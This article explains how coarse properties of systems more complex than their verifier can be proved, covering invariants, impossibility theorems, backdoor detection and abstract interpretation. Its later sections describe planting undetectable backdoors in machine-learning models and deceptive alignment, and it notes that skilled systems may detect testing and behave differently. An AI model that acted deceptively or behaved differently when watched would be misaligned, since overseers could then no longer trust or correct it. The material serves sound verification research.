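# Guaranteeing coarse properties of systems more complex than their verifier

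## What is a guarantee about a system too complex to follow?

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves statements about how a program or machine will behave. In easy cases, the person writing the proof understands the system completely, but often the system is too large, too fast or too clever for anyone to work out what it will do next. The question is then whether anyone can still prove something broad about it, such as that it never exceeds its budget or never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track. A broad statement like this is a *coarse property*, meaning that it depends only on a few summary features of the system's behaviour. The *verifier* is the person or program that must decide whether the property holds, with less computing power, knowledge or skill than the system has.

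Physicists have long made predictions about systems too complex to follow in detail. An office room holds roughly 10²⁵ air molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010), each follows a chaotic path that is unpredictable beyond a few collisions. The room's temperature is still easy to predict. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld found something similar in cellular automata, rows of cells that each update by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' values. Some automata seem to allow no shortcut, so learning their state after a million steps requires running all million. Even these can become predictable when the observer needs only coarse-grained information.

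A coarse prediction is weaker than a guarantee. All the air in a room could in principle gather in one corner, and physicists predict that it won't because that is extremely unlikely. But if the room is sealed and insulated, they can guarantee that its total energy stays the same, because no collision changes the total, whatever paths the molecules take.

### States, steps and behaviours

The vocabulary here comes largely from Leslie Lamport's work on proofs about programs whose parts run at the same time. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024), a *state* is an assignment of values to variables, such as the balance of every account at a bank. A *step* takes the system from one state to the next. The verifier describes a *system* by giving its possible starting states, a relation specifying which states may follow which, and, where it matters,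 which steps must eventually happen. A *behaviour* is an infinite sequence of states that starts and moves as the description permits. A system that halts counts as repeating its last state for ever.

The relation can allow many next states from the same state without specifying how the system picks one. A verifier that doesn't know how an agent chooses its actions can therefore list every action available to the agent and leave the choice unspecified.

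*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of behaviours. A system has the property if all its behaviours are in the set, so one bad behaviour among billions makes the claim false. An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and at every later moment. It is an *inductive invariant* if every step from a state where it holds preserves it, even if the system never reaches that state. This reduces a claim about every moment to two checks, one on the starting states and one on an arbitrary step. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) uses this method because programs with several processes have too many possible execution sequences to test exhaustively. Two processes of 20 steps each, for example, can interleave in about 138 billion ways.

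### An agent that can only transfer money

Suppose an opaque agent runs the accounts of a bank. Nobody knows how it works or what it is trying to do, and it may be cleverer than everyone who works there. It can change balances only by calling one short function, which moves a whole number x from account a to account b:

```
transfer(a, b, x):
    if x < 0 or x > balance[a]: refuse
    balance[a] = balance[a] - x
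    balance[b] = balance[b] + x
```

Let T be the sum of all balances at the start, when no balance is negative. The claim is that the sum always equals T and no balance is ever negative.

If both statements hold before a call, they hold after it, whatever call the agent makes. If the function refuses the call, nothing changes. If it accepts, then 0 ≤ x ≤ balance[a]. When a and b are different accounts, a ends with balance[a] − x, which is at least zero, and b ends with no less than it had before. No other account changes, so the total changes by −x + x = 0. When a and b are the same account, the function subtracts x and then adds it back, so its balance is unchanged. Since both statements held at the start, they hold after any number of calls.

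The proof covers every call, whatever the values of a, b and x, so it holds however the agent reasons. Even if the agent plans a thousand moves ahead, each move is one of these calls.

The case where a and b are the same account has led to real financial losses. *Finding smart contract vulnerabilities with ConCert's property-based testing framework* (Milo, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) describes the iToken, a digital token whose transfer code read both balances into temporary variables before writing the new ones. If someone sent x tokens to their own account, the second write used the old balance and overwrote the subtraction, so the account gained x. In September 2020 an attacker used this bug, which two audits had missed, to steal $8 million worth of cryptocurrency. Swapping two lines would have fixed the code. Milo and colleagues ran random tests of the property that the sum of balances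 stays the same, and the tests found the self-transfer bug without anyone having to think of that case beforehand. An attempt at the proof above would have failed on the same case.

Automating even this small proof takes some work. As Elad, Rain and colleagues explain in *Summing Up Smart Transitions*, the number of accounts has no fixed limit, so a reasoning program has to relate a change in one or two balances to a sum of arbitrary length. Standard automated provers cannot directly express such a sum. Elad and colleagues built a logic for it and found that a small fragment, with one set of balances and no addition or comparison of sizes, is decidable, meaning an algorithm can settle every question in it. A somewhat richer version is undecidable. They also found encodings that let existing provers handle common transactions in practice.

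The proof assumes that no other code writes to the balances, that two calls never overlap, and that adding x to a large balance never overflows the computer's number format. These assumptions belong to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Something outside the function must also ensure that the agent can reach the money only through that function.

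The proof does not guarantee anything about who ends up with the money. The agent can move every customer's savings into one account using only permitted calls, while the total stays constant and no balance goes negative. "Alice keeps at least 100" is not an invariant of this system, because one permitted call can break it. To protect Alice, the bank would need a stricter function, such as one that requires her signature, and a new proof.

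### Safety and liveness

An agent that never calls `transfer` also satisfies both statements, but it is not much use to a bank because it makes no payments. Lamport distinguished *safety properties*, which are requirements that something will not happen, such as a negative balance, from *liveness properties*, which are requirements that something must happen, such as every payment order eventually going through.

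Alpern and Schneider defined the difference precisely. When a behaviour violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch of it already contains the violation, and nothing later can repair it. For a liveness property, every finite stretch can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. A finite record can therefore show that an account was overdrawn, and when. No finite record can refute the promise that a payment will eventually arrive, because a payment that has not arrived after ten years might still arrive tomorrow. They also proved that every property, in their sense of a set of behaviours, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong answer (safety) and does stop (liveness).

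Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariance argument like the one for `transfer`. A liveness proof needs a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the number of orders ahead in the queue, and an argument that it keeps falling until the good thing happens. This second argument is not available for the opaque agent, because nothing forces it to act. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because "every order goes through within two days" fails at an identifiable moment. Meeting the deadline still requires somebody to do the work.

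This sense of "safety" is narrower than the one used in discussions of AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper calling for AI systems with quantitative guarantees, uses the word for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form.

### Sound and complete verifiers

*Sciduction* (2012) defines a verification problem as a triple of a system, an environment and a property. It calls a verifier *sound* if the verifier answers yes only when the system has the property while running in that environment. A *complete* verifier answers yes whenever the system has the property in that environment.

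The old schoolroom check of casting out nines shows that a check can be complete without being sound. To check 123 × 456 = 56,088, a pupil replaces each number by its remainder on division by 9, found by summing digits, and does the small multiplication instead. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*, notes that a mismatch proves there is an error somewhere, while agreement can be a coincidence. As a way of certifying answers, the check is complete because every right answer passes, but it is unsound because some wrong answers pass too, such as 56,808, which has two digits swapped.

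This check works fairly well against honest mistakes, since a random wrong answer passes only about one time in nine. But it is nearly useless against a pupil who wants to cheat, because the pupil can pick an error that is a multiple of 9. Any unsound verifier has the same weakness when it checks a system more skilled than itself, which is the main reason to give up completeness rather than soundness when a verifier can't have both.

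*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* records the standard result that no method of program verification can be at once sound, complete, fully automatic and certain to finish, unless the program's memory is finite. Monniaux observes that designers of sound program analyses commonly give up completeness from the outset. Such an analysis will sometimes fail to certify a correct program. A verifier that never certifies anything is also sound, so the usefulness of an analysis depends on how often it fails in this way.

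### Four ways to be more complex than the verifier

"More complex" can mean at least four things, and a technique that copes with one may do nothing for another.

A system may have *more states* than the verifier could list, as the bank does with unlimited accounts. Inductive invariants work well here because the verifier has to check only one arbitrary step. Abstractions also work well. They are simplified models whose possible behaviours include all those of the real system.

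The system may have *more computing power* than its verifier. A page or so of code could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but no existing computer could finish the search. In this case the verifier needs a *certificate*, which is evidence that may be hard to find but is easy to check. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people need not understand a system or the proof about it if they understand the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long.

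The system may have a *longer description* than the verifier can read, like a neural network with hundreds of billions of weights. An invariant helps little if the verifier must read all the weights to find out what one step does. The length of the description doesn't affect statistical testing. It doesn't affect the `transfer` proof either, because that proof uses no facts about the agent's internals.

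The system may instead have *greater skill* than its verifier. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) imagines a novice facing a strong chess program. The novice cannot foresee the program's moves but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. In a harder version, the system wins by means that the verifier would not recognise even when shown them, just as someone from the eleventh century would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner. Blocking each strategy one can think of is hopeless against such a system, but a proof that covers every available action doesn't require a list of strategies. Testing is less reliable than such a proof because, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, a skilled system may detect that it is being tested and behave accordingly.

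A skilled system may also find actions that a guarantee about "every available action" did not take into account. Yudkowsky gives the example of a machine that plays tic-tac-toe. A person who knows the basic strategies can always force a draw, but the proof of this covers only moves on the board. The guarantee fails if the machine can use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

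### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

One can also be confident about a system one cannot follow in a way that is easy to mistake for a guarantee. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. If they could, they would have been able to play as well as it did by making those moves themselves. This is *Vinge's principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write the story of a human with amplified intelligence. The principle has exceptions in games like tic-tac-toe, where the weaker party already knows perfect play.

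The programmers nevertheless expected Deep Blue to win. *Vingean uncertainty* is being surer of the outcome than of the actions that lead to it. To show that this confidence does not come from predicting moves, Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a player that draws each move at random from the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's move. If the observer thinks 20 moves are equally likely, RandomBlue plays each with probability 5%. The observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unlikely move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage that the observer missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably just a bad move.

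All of the extra confidence comes from believing that Deep Blue selects moves in order to win and that it is good at doing so. Both beliefs are well supported, but either could be false on a given day. A programming error might make it misjudge one rare type of position, or it might meet a stronger opponent. The forecast of a win would then fail without contradicting any theorem.

The `transfer` proof has no premise about the agent's goals or ability, so the total is still T even if the agent is a random number generator or a thief. The forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on its ability, and fails if RandomBlue takes its place. A guarantee about Deep Blue in the stricter sense would be something like "it never makes an illegal move", proved from a short program that rejects illegal moves before they reach the board. Such a guarantee is generally much less informative than a forecast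 of who will win. But when a system's goal is in doubt, evidence of its skill is not reassuring, because it only makes the system more likely to achieve whatever goal it has.

### How strong a claim

Claims about complex systems come in three strengths. The strongest is a *proof for all behaviours*, such as the one for `transfer`. Such a proof holds without exception if the description of the system and its surroundings is right.

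The next kind of guarantee is a *bound with stated confidence*, for instance that a system fails on at most one input in a thousand, with 95% confidence. Such a claim allows for some failures, and for a small chance that the bound is wrong because the tests happened to go well. The stated confidence needs checking. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, a car that fails exactly that often would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, so the test supports the bound with only about 63% confidence. They add that the inference breaks down if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

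The weakest is an *estimate without a bound*. It may be very accurate, as the forecast about Deep Blue was, but it comes with no stated limit on its error.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a finer scale, from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly systematic testing. At levels 6 and 7, the method would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, but it guarantees nothing definite when stopped after a finite time, so in practice it still gives only an estimate. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including the case where that bound is zero. They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees, but concede that reaching it currently takes much specialised labour, even for fairly simple properties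 of software.

The ordering is by certainty, which has little to do with importance. For example, a customer of the bank above has a proof that the total never changes, but at best an estimate of whether the agent will empty her account.

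## Do impossibility theorems rule such guarantees out?

Several well-known theorems seem to rule out guarantees about systems that their verifier cannot follow. The oldest concern computer programs in general. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt on that input. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what a program does in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

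### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is *behavioural* if it depends only on what the program outputs, not on how its code is written, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it.

To see why, suppose someone had a procedure that decides whether a program ever outputs the word "launch". For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that runs A on i, discards A's output, and then outputs "launch". The new program outputs "launch" if and only if A halts on i, so the procedure could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for every other non-trivial property if, instead of outputting "launch", the new program runs some program B that has the property when a program that runs forever without output lacks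 it, or lacks the property when such a program has it.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, describe the same obstacle as a contest. Suppose a verifier can read the code of any AI model and always answer whether the model's outputs are acceptable. An opponent can build a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and gives a bad output exactly when the verifier approves. This requires the model to have at least as much computing power as the verifier, so the systems that can do it are the ones that are hardest to oversee. But a sound verifier withholds approval from this model, which then behaves well, so the verifier's only error is failing to approve one acceptable model.

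For safety properties, a sound verifier must miss some acceptable programs, even if it can run forever on hard cases. Suppose a sound verifier eventually approved every program that never outputs "launch". We could then decide whether any given program ever outputs "launch" by running it alongside the verifier until either the program output the word or the verifier approved the program. One of these would always happen, so we would have a decision procedure that Rice's theorem rules out. The theorem does not determine whether the missed programs include any that people want to run.

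The theorem also doesn't apply to the bank whose opaque agent can move money only by calling `transfer`. Every possible system made of some agent plus that function keeps the total constant, so the property is trivial within this class, and the verifier never has to decide anything about the agent.

### Systems built to be provable

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so Melo and colleagues recommend avoiding them. A designer can start from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

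Melo and colleagues also want the system always to halt, because nobody can judge an output that the system never produces. An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier could in principle try all 2^L of them, but this is infeasible in practice. A text of 38 characters, at 8 bits each, has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to attach a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output given the input. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. The combined system then passes the judge's test on every input, whatever the network does. They concede that the default may make the system less accurate, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

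An AI agent runs a model in a loop, so the agent may never halt even if each run of the model does. One proposed remedy is a counter or similar mechanism that forces the agent into one of a small set of final states after a limited number of steps. The suggested number of final states is about 32, which is few enough for specialists to examine each one.

Guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable if the system has finitely many possible inputs, as in Melo and colleagues' neural network example. They go too far by leaving out this condition, because the claim is false when inputs can be arbitrarily long. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program A for n steps, and output "launch" if A has halted by then and "fine" otherwise. The first program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever outputs "launch" means deciding whether A ever halts.

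Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness helps much less than Melo and colleagues suppose. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle any property of one fixed finite system. But he argues that a guarantee for a general AI has to cover every finite configuration it might run in, including those it might produce by modifying itself. He then invokes a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It shows that no procedure can list all the statements of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for every" and "there exists") that are true in every finite structure.

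Gumbau Mezquita adds that even one fixed configuration can be too hard to check. He argues that in a language rich enough to specify the behaviour of a self-improving agent, the worst cases are *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for such problems. He concludes that no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

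This trilemma applies to a method that must work for every specification in the language. Worst-case hardness describes a whole family of problems and doesn't make any particular member hard. Gumbau Mezquita uses the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any monitor to search. Yet anyone who knows the rules can prove that a bishop always stays on squares of the colour it started on, because no diagonal move changes the colour.

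He also reads too much into Trakhtenbrot's theorem when he infers that a certificate for a bounded domain cannot be universal. The proof about `transfer` is a universal certificate of this kind, because it holds for a bank with any finite number of accounts. The theorem rules out a procedure that finds every statement that is true for all finite sizes, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular one.

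### Does complex behaviour escape certification?

A different argument starts from the complexity of the behaviour. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record.

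Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x containing the input, the output and the policy the output should obey. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan assumes that, for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. Some compliant strings therefore have very high Kolmogorov complexity K(x), because there aren't enough short programs to describe them all. He then proves that a sound formal theory whose proofs a computer can list cannot prove any statement "P(x) and K(x) > n" once n is large enough. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above a certain complexity.

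The theorem is true, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a theory of this kind cannot prove "K(x) > n" for large n, whatever x is. A program could search through all the theory's proofs until it found one showing that some string has complexity above n, and then print that string. If the search routine takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, storing n adds only about 20 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that had been proved to need more than a million. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof.

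Hasan's proof is this argument with P(x) added to the statement to be proved. Nobody can prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" if they can't prove K(x) > n, but this is no evidence that P(x) is hard to prove by itself.

The gap appears when P(x) is "the first bit of x is 0". Exactly half of all strings of each length satisfy P, so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 1, and some of these strings are within about a bit of the maximum complexity for their length. Yet a verifier can prove that any of them complies by reading one bit. Similarly, a car's log might contain millions of bits of noisy camera images and one commanded speed, but a verifier checking compliance with a speed limit needs only the speed. In general, if a program that always halts can check P, then any theory strong enough to derive that program's steps can prove P(x) for every compliant x, however complex.

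Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output as a remedy. This is reasonable, but it depends on compliant outputs having proofs that the fixed checker accepts, and he concludes that the complex ones do not.

### Must a controller be as complex as what it controls?

People sometimes cite two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as evidence that a simple overseer can't control a complex system. One is the *law of requisite variety*, from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

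Ashby imagines a table with a row for each possible disturbance to a system, a column for each response available to a regulator, and the resulting outcome in each cell. Suppose that under any single response, different disturbances always produce different outcomes. Each outcome then appears at most once per column, so with R responses, at most R disturbances can lead to the same outcome. If there are D disturbances, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 100 disturbances and 10 responses, at least 10 different outcomes remain possible. To hold the outcome constant, the regulator would need at least 100 responses.

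The result depends mainly on the condition on the columns, which often fails for coarse properties. If the same outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the same counting gives a lower limit of D/(kR). For a coarse property, k is large because many detailed states count as one outcome. In the bank, a single response, refusing the call, leaves the total unchanged for any of the infinitely many improper calls the agent could make. A roof keeps a floor dry under every pattern of raindrops without making any response.

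So the regulator needs only enough variety to match the disturbances that would otherwise reach the variables it has to hold fixed, not the variety of the whole system. The law also concerns only how many responses the regulator has, not how hard it is to choose the right one. A filter that either allows or blocks each message has two responses, which is enough to keep out every harmful message. Choosing between them may still be infeasible. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that filtering a language model's prompts and outputs can be computationally intractable.

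The other result is the *good regulator theorem*, from Roger Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In its set-up, the system's state and the regulator's action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Its action is therefore a function of the state, and this function is all they mean by a "model". This result is much weaker than the title's suggestion that an overseer must contain a replica of the system.

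Such a function can send a vast number of states to one action. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it is a model of the house in this sense, although it represents nothing about the walls, the weather or the people inside. A regulator that does the same thing in every state also counts as a model. The theorem doesn't require good outcomes either. A regulator that holds a room at exactly 50 degrees counts as successful under the theorem because it makes the temperature perfectly predictable.

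Both results apply to regulators, which act on a system while it runs. A verifier instead establishes that a statement about the system is true. Neither result requires the verifier to be as complex as the system.

### Faults that no feasible inspection can find

Cryptography poses a more serious obstacle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But the company may have planted a *backdoor*, which lets it use a secret key to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The company could sell this service to applicants.

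Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that such backdoors can be undetectable to any verifier with feasible computing power, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. How general the result is depends on the verifier's access:

| The verifier can | The result covers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| submit inputs and see outputs ("black-box" access) | any classifier | secure digital signatures exist |
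| read every weight and all the training data ("white-box" access) | classifiers trained by a method called random Fourier features | certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| read every weight and all the training data ("white-box" access) | a type of random network with one hidden layer | finding a cluster of mutually linked points hidden in a random network is hard |

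With black-box access, the verifier cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. With white-box access, it cannot tell a backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

The white-box result severely limits any sound verifier. Suppose an inspector certifies 90% of honest networks of one of these kinds as free of backdoors. It must also certify almost exactly 90% of the backdoored ones, because any noticeable difference between the two rates would provide a way to detect backdoors. A sound inspector can't certify backdoored networks, so it must refuse nearly all honest ones too. This is a stronger limit than Rice's theorem, which guarantees only that a sound verifier fails to certify some programs that have the property, and those may all be contrived.

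The same reasoning applies to certificates of *robustness*, which promise that small changes to an input won't change the answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a hypothetical training method that always produces robust classifiers. If a trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the trainer can produce a classifier that no feasible test distinguishes from a robust one, even though a small change to any input flips its answer.

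*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the 2022 white-box constructions have only one hidden layer. In the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can find even stronger manipulations than the key provides. The paper proves that deep networks with certain restrictions, including a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, can contain a backdoor that lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power has almost no chance of telling the backdoored networks from honest ones.

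Honest networks of this type also contain such pairs, so a certificate that no such pair exists would be false for them too. Finding the pairs without the key is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The only thing the verifier can't discover, then, is whether somebody holds a key.

In all of these results, the trainer controls the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that if the training method is standard, the client could supply those numbers and demand a proof that the trainer ran the method correctly. This is much harder when the client is also paying for the trainer's expertise in designing the method.

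### Checking one input at a time

A verifier that cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input triggers one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a function f from some class, such as all decision trees below a certain size. The attacker then receives a randomly drawn input, the trigger, and chooses a second function f* from the same class, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to work out which. The defender can read the function's full description.

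The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* would play symmetrical roles and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class's functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For neural networks it is roughly the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of its research. The defender trains several new models, each on a small random sample of the suspect function's answers, and has them vote on the given input. Small samples mostly miss the few inputs where f and f* differ, so the vote usually matches f's answer. If the suspect function disagrees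 with the vote, the defender raises the alarm.

A defender with limited computing power can defend some classes of functions but not others. It can efficiently defend any class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. Decision trees with uniformly random inputs are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and the defender only has to count the questions.

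Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, and f and f* differ on at most one input in a trillion. For the difference to be that rare, the trigger's paths through f and f* must contain at least 40 questions in total, so at least one path has 20 or more. But fewer than one random input in 1,000 follows a path that long through f. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the input's path through the tree has 20 or more questions, and will be wrong less than 0.1% of the time in either case.

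No such defence exists for general Boolean circuits of moderate (polynomial) size if two cryptographic assumptions hold: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker can then make f and f* differ on a single input, and a defender with feasible computing power does barely better than guessing, even when given that input. ARC notes that circuits can express essentially anything neural networks can.

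ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it finds clues that training is over. The two differ in ways that make deceptive alignment easier to defend against in some respects and harder in others. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuits. Developers can also watch the whole training process, whereas the defender in the circuit construction can't see the attacker's secret key, which would make the trigger easy to find. But a deceptive system's trigger would depend on its own reasoning instead of being chosen at random, which undermines the voting strategy. Training new models might also reproduce the fault that the defender is looking for.

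### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A third option is to make any backdoor harmless without learning whether there was one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there were none.

Their idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we can draw a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and use it again to add the results. Each attempt makes three calls on randomised inputs, so it is right more often than not. Repeating it with fresh values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without anyone having to find out which inputs the program gets wrong.

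Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to prediction when the true answers lie close to a linear function of the inputs. To predict the answer for a suspect input, their method picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, queries the untrusted model at both, and extrapolates along the line to the input. It repeats this many times and takes the median. The attacker can corrupt the model near the suspect input, but corrupting it at most of the random points would reduce its accuracy, which the client can test. The method needs no new training examples, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables.

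With 1,000 input variables, guaranteeing a prediction to within 1 unit requires a model that is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. Methods also exist for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

These guarantees depend on an assumption about the task, such as that the true answers are nearly linear. They assume nothing about the untrusted model beyond what the client can check. Nobody knows of a suitable assumption for recognising faces or writing software. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real systems.

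### A verifier with one system in front of it

Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem and Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma apply only to a universal verifier, which must answer correctly for every system in a broad class. They don't rule out proving one property of one given system. Chaitin's theorem does apply to individual strings, but it only limits proofs that a string is complex, and a guarantee of good behaviour doesn't need such a proof.

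Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita also cites, can prevent a verifier from proving a true claim about a single system. Take a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and outputs "launch" if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never outputs "launch". But proving this from the axioms would amount to proving their consistency from the axioms themselves, which Gödel showed is impossible for consistent axioms of this strength. The verifier can get around this by also assuming that the axioms are consistent, which anyone who trusts proofs from them already believes. A designer can also avoid building such a program.

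The backdoor theorems matter most to a verifier with one system to judge. Strictly, they concern networks drawn at random from a training procedure, but a network received from a supplier is one of these. The theorems apply when an untrusted party controlled the training, the verifier has only the finished network and limited computing power, and the property fails if the network misbehaves on even a few rare inputs. They do not apply to properties that hold whatever the network does, such as the constant total in the bank.

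## How can a simplified model cover every behaviour of a complex one?

A verifier that cannot examine a complex system can sometimes examine a simplified model, or abstraction, instead. The abstraction's possible behaviours include all those of the real system, so anything that never happens in the abstraction never happens in the real system either. The abstraction can be small because it may also have behaviours that the real system lacks.

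### Calculating with ranges

The computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the standard theory of such simplified models, *abstract interpretation*, in 1977. A *concrete state* of a program gives the exact value of every variable. An *abstract state* stands for a set of concrete states, such as all those in which x lies between 2 and 5.

Two maps connect the concrete and abstract levels. The map α takes a set of concrete states to an abstract state that covers it, and γ takes an abstract state to the set of concrete states it represents. In an example from *Sound, Precise, and Fast Abstract Interpretation with Tristate Numbers* (2021), α turns {2, 4, 5} into the interval [2, 5], and γ turns that interval into {2, 3, 4, 5}, which adds 3 to the original set. The maps form a *Galois connection* if, for every set S and every abstract state a, α(S) lies within a exactly when S lies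 within γ(a). This guarantees that α(S) is the tightest abstract state that covers S.

Each program instruction f also needs an abstract counterpart g that works on abstract states. The analysis is sound if f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(g(a)) for every abstract state a, meaning that if a covers the state before the instruction, g(a) covers the state after it. If the first abstract state covers every possible starting state, the abstract run covers every real run, however long.

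Take a short loop:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 3
```

Suppose the analysis tracks the range of x at the point where the program tests whether x < 100. The range starts as [0, 0]. Adding 3 gives [3, 3], and the smallest interval that covers both is [0, 3]. The next pass gives [0, 6], then [0, 9]. The range stops growing after 34 passes, at [0, 102]. With a limit of a billion, this would take hundreds of millions of passes, and for some loops it would never end.

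*Widening* avoids the wait by jumping to a looser bound. In a simple version, if a bound has just moved, the analysis replaces it with infinity. After the first pass the upper bound has moved from 0 to 3, so the range becomes [0, ∞). Another pass checks this guess. Values that pass the loop's test lie in [0, 99], adding 3 gives [3, 102], and including the starting value gives [0, 102]. This lies inside [0, ∞), so the guess is an inductive invariant and holds throughout the loop. The tighter range [0, 102] is also safe to use, because a sound pass produced it from a range that already covered every possible value.

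The analysis needs two passes whether the limit is a hundred or a billion. Researchers bound the outputs of neural networks in a similar way, by passing ranges of values through the layers.

### False alarms

When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so the analysis gives the range [100, 102], although the true value is always 102. If a later instruction crashed whenever x was 101, the analysis would warn of a crash that cannot happen. *Abstract Interpretation*, Cousot's overview of the field, calls this a *false alarm*. A second analysis that tracked remainders would remove it by showing that x is always a multiple of 3.

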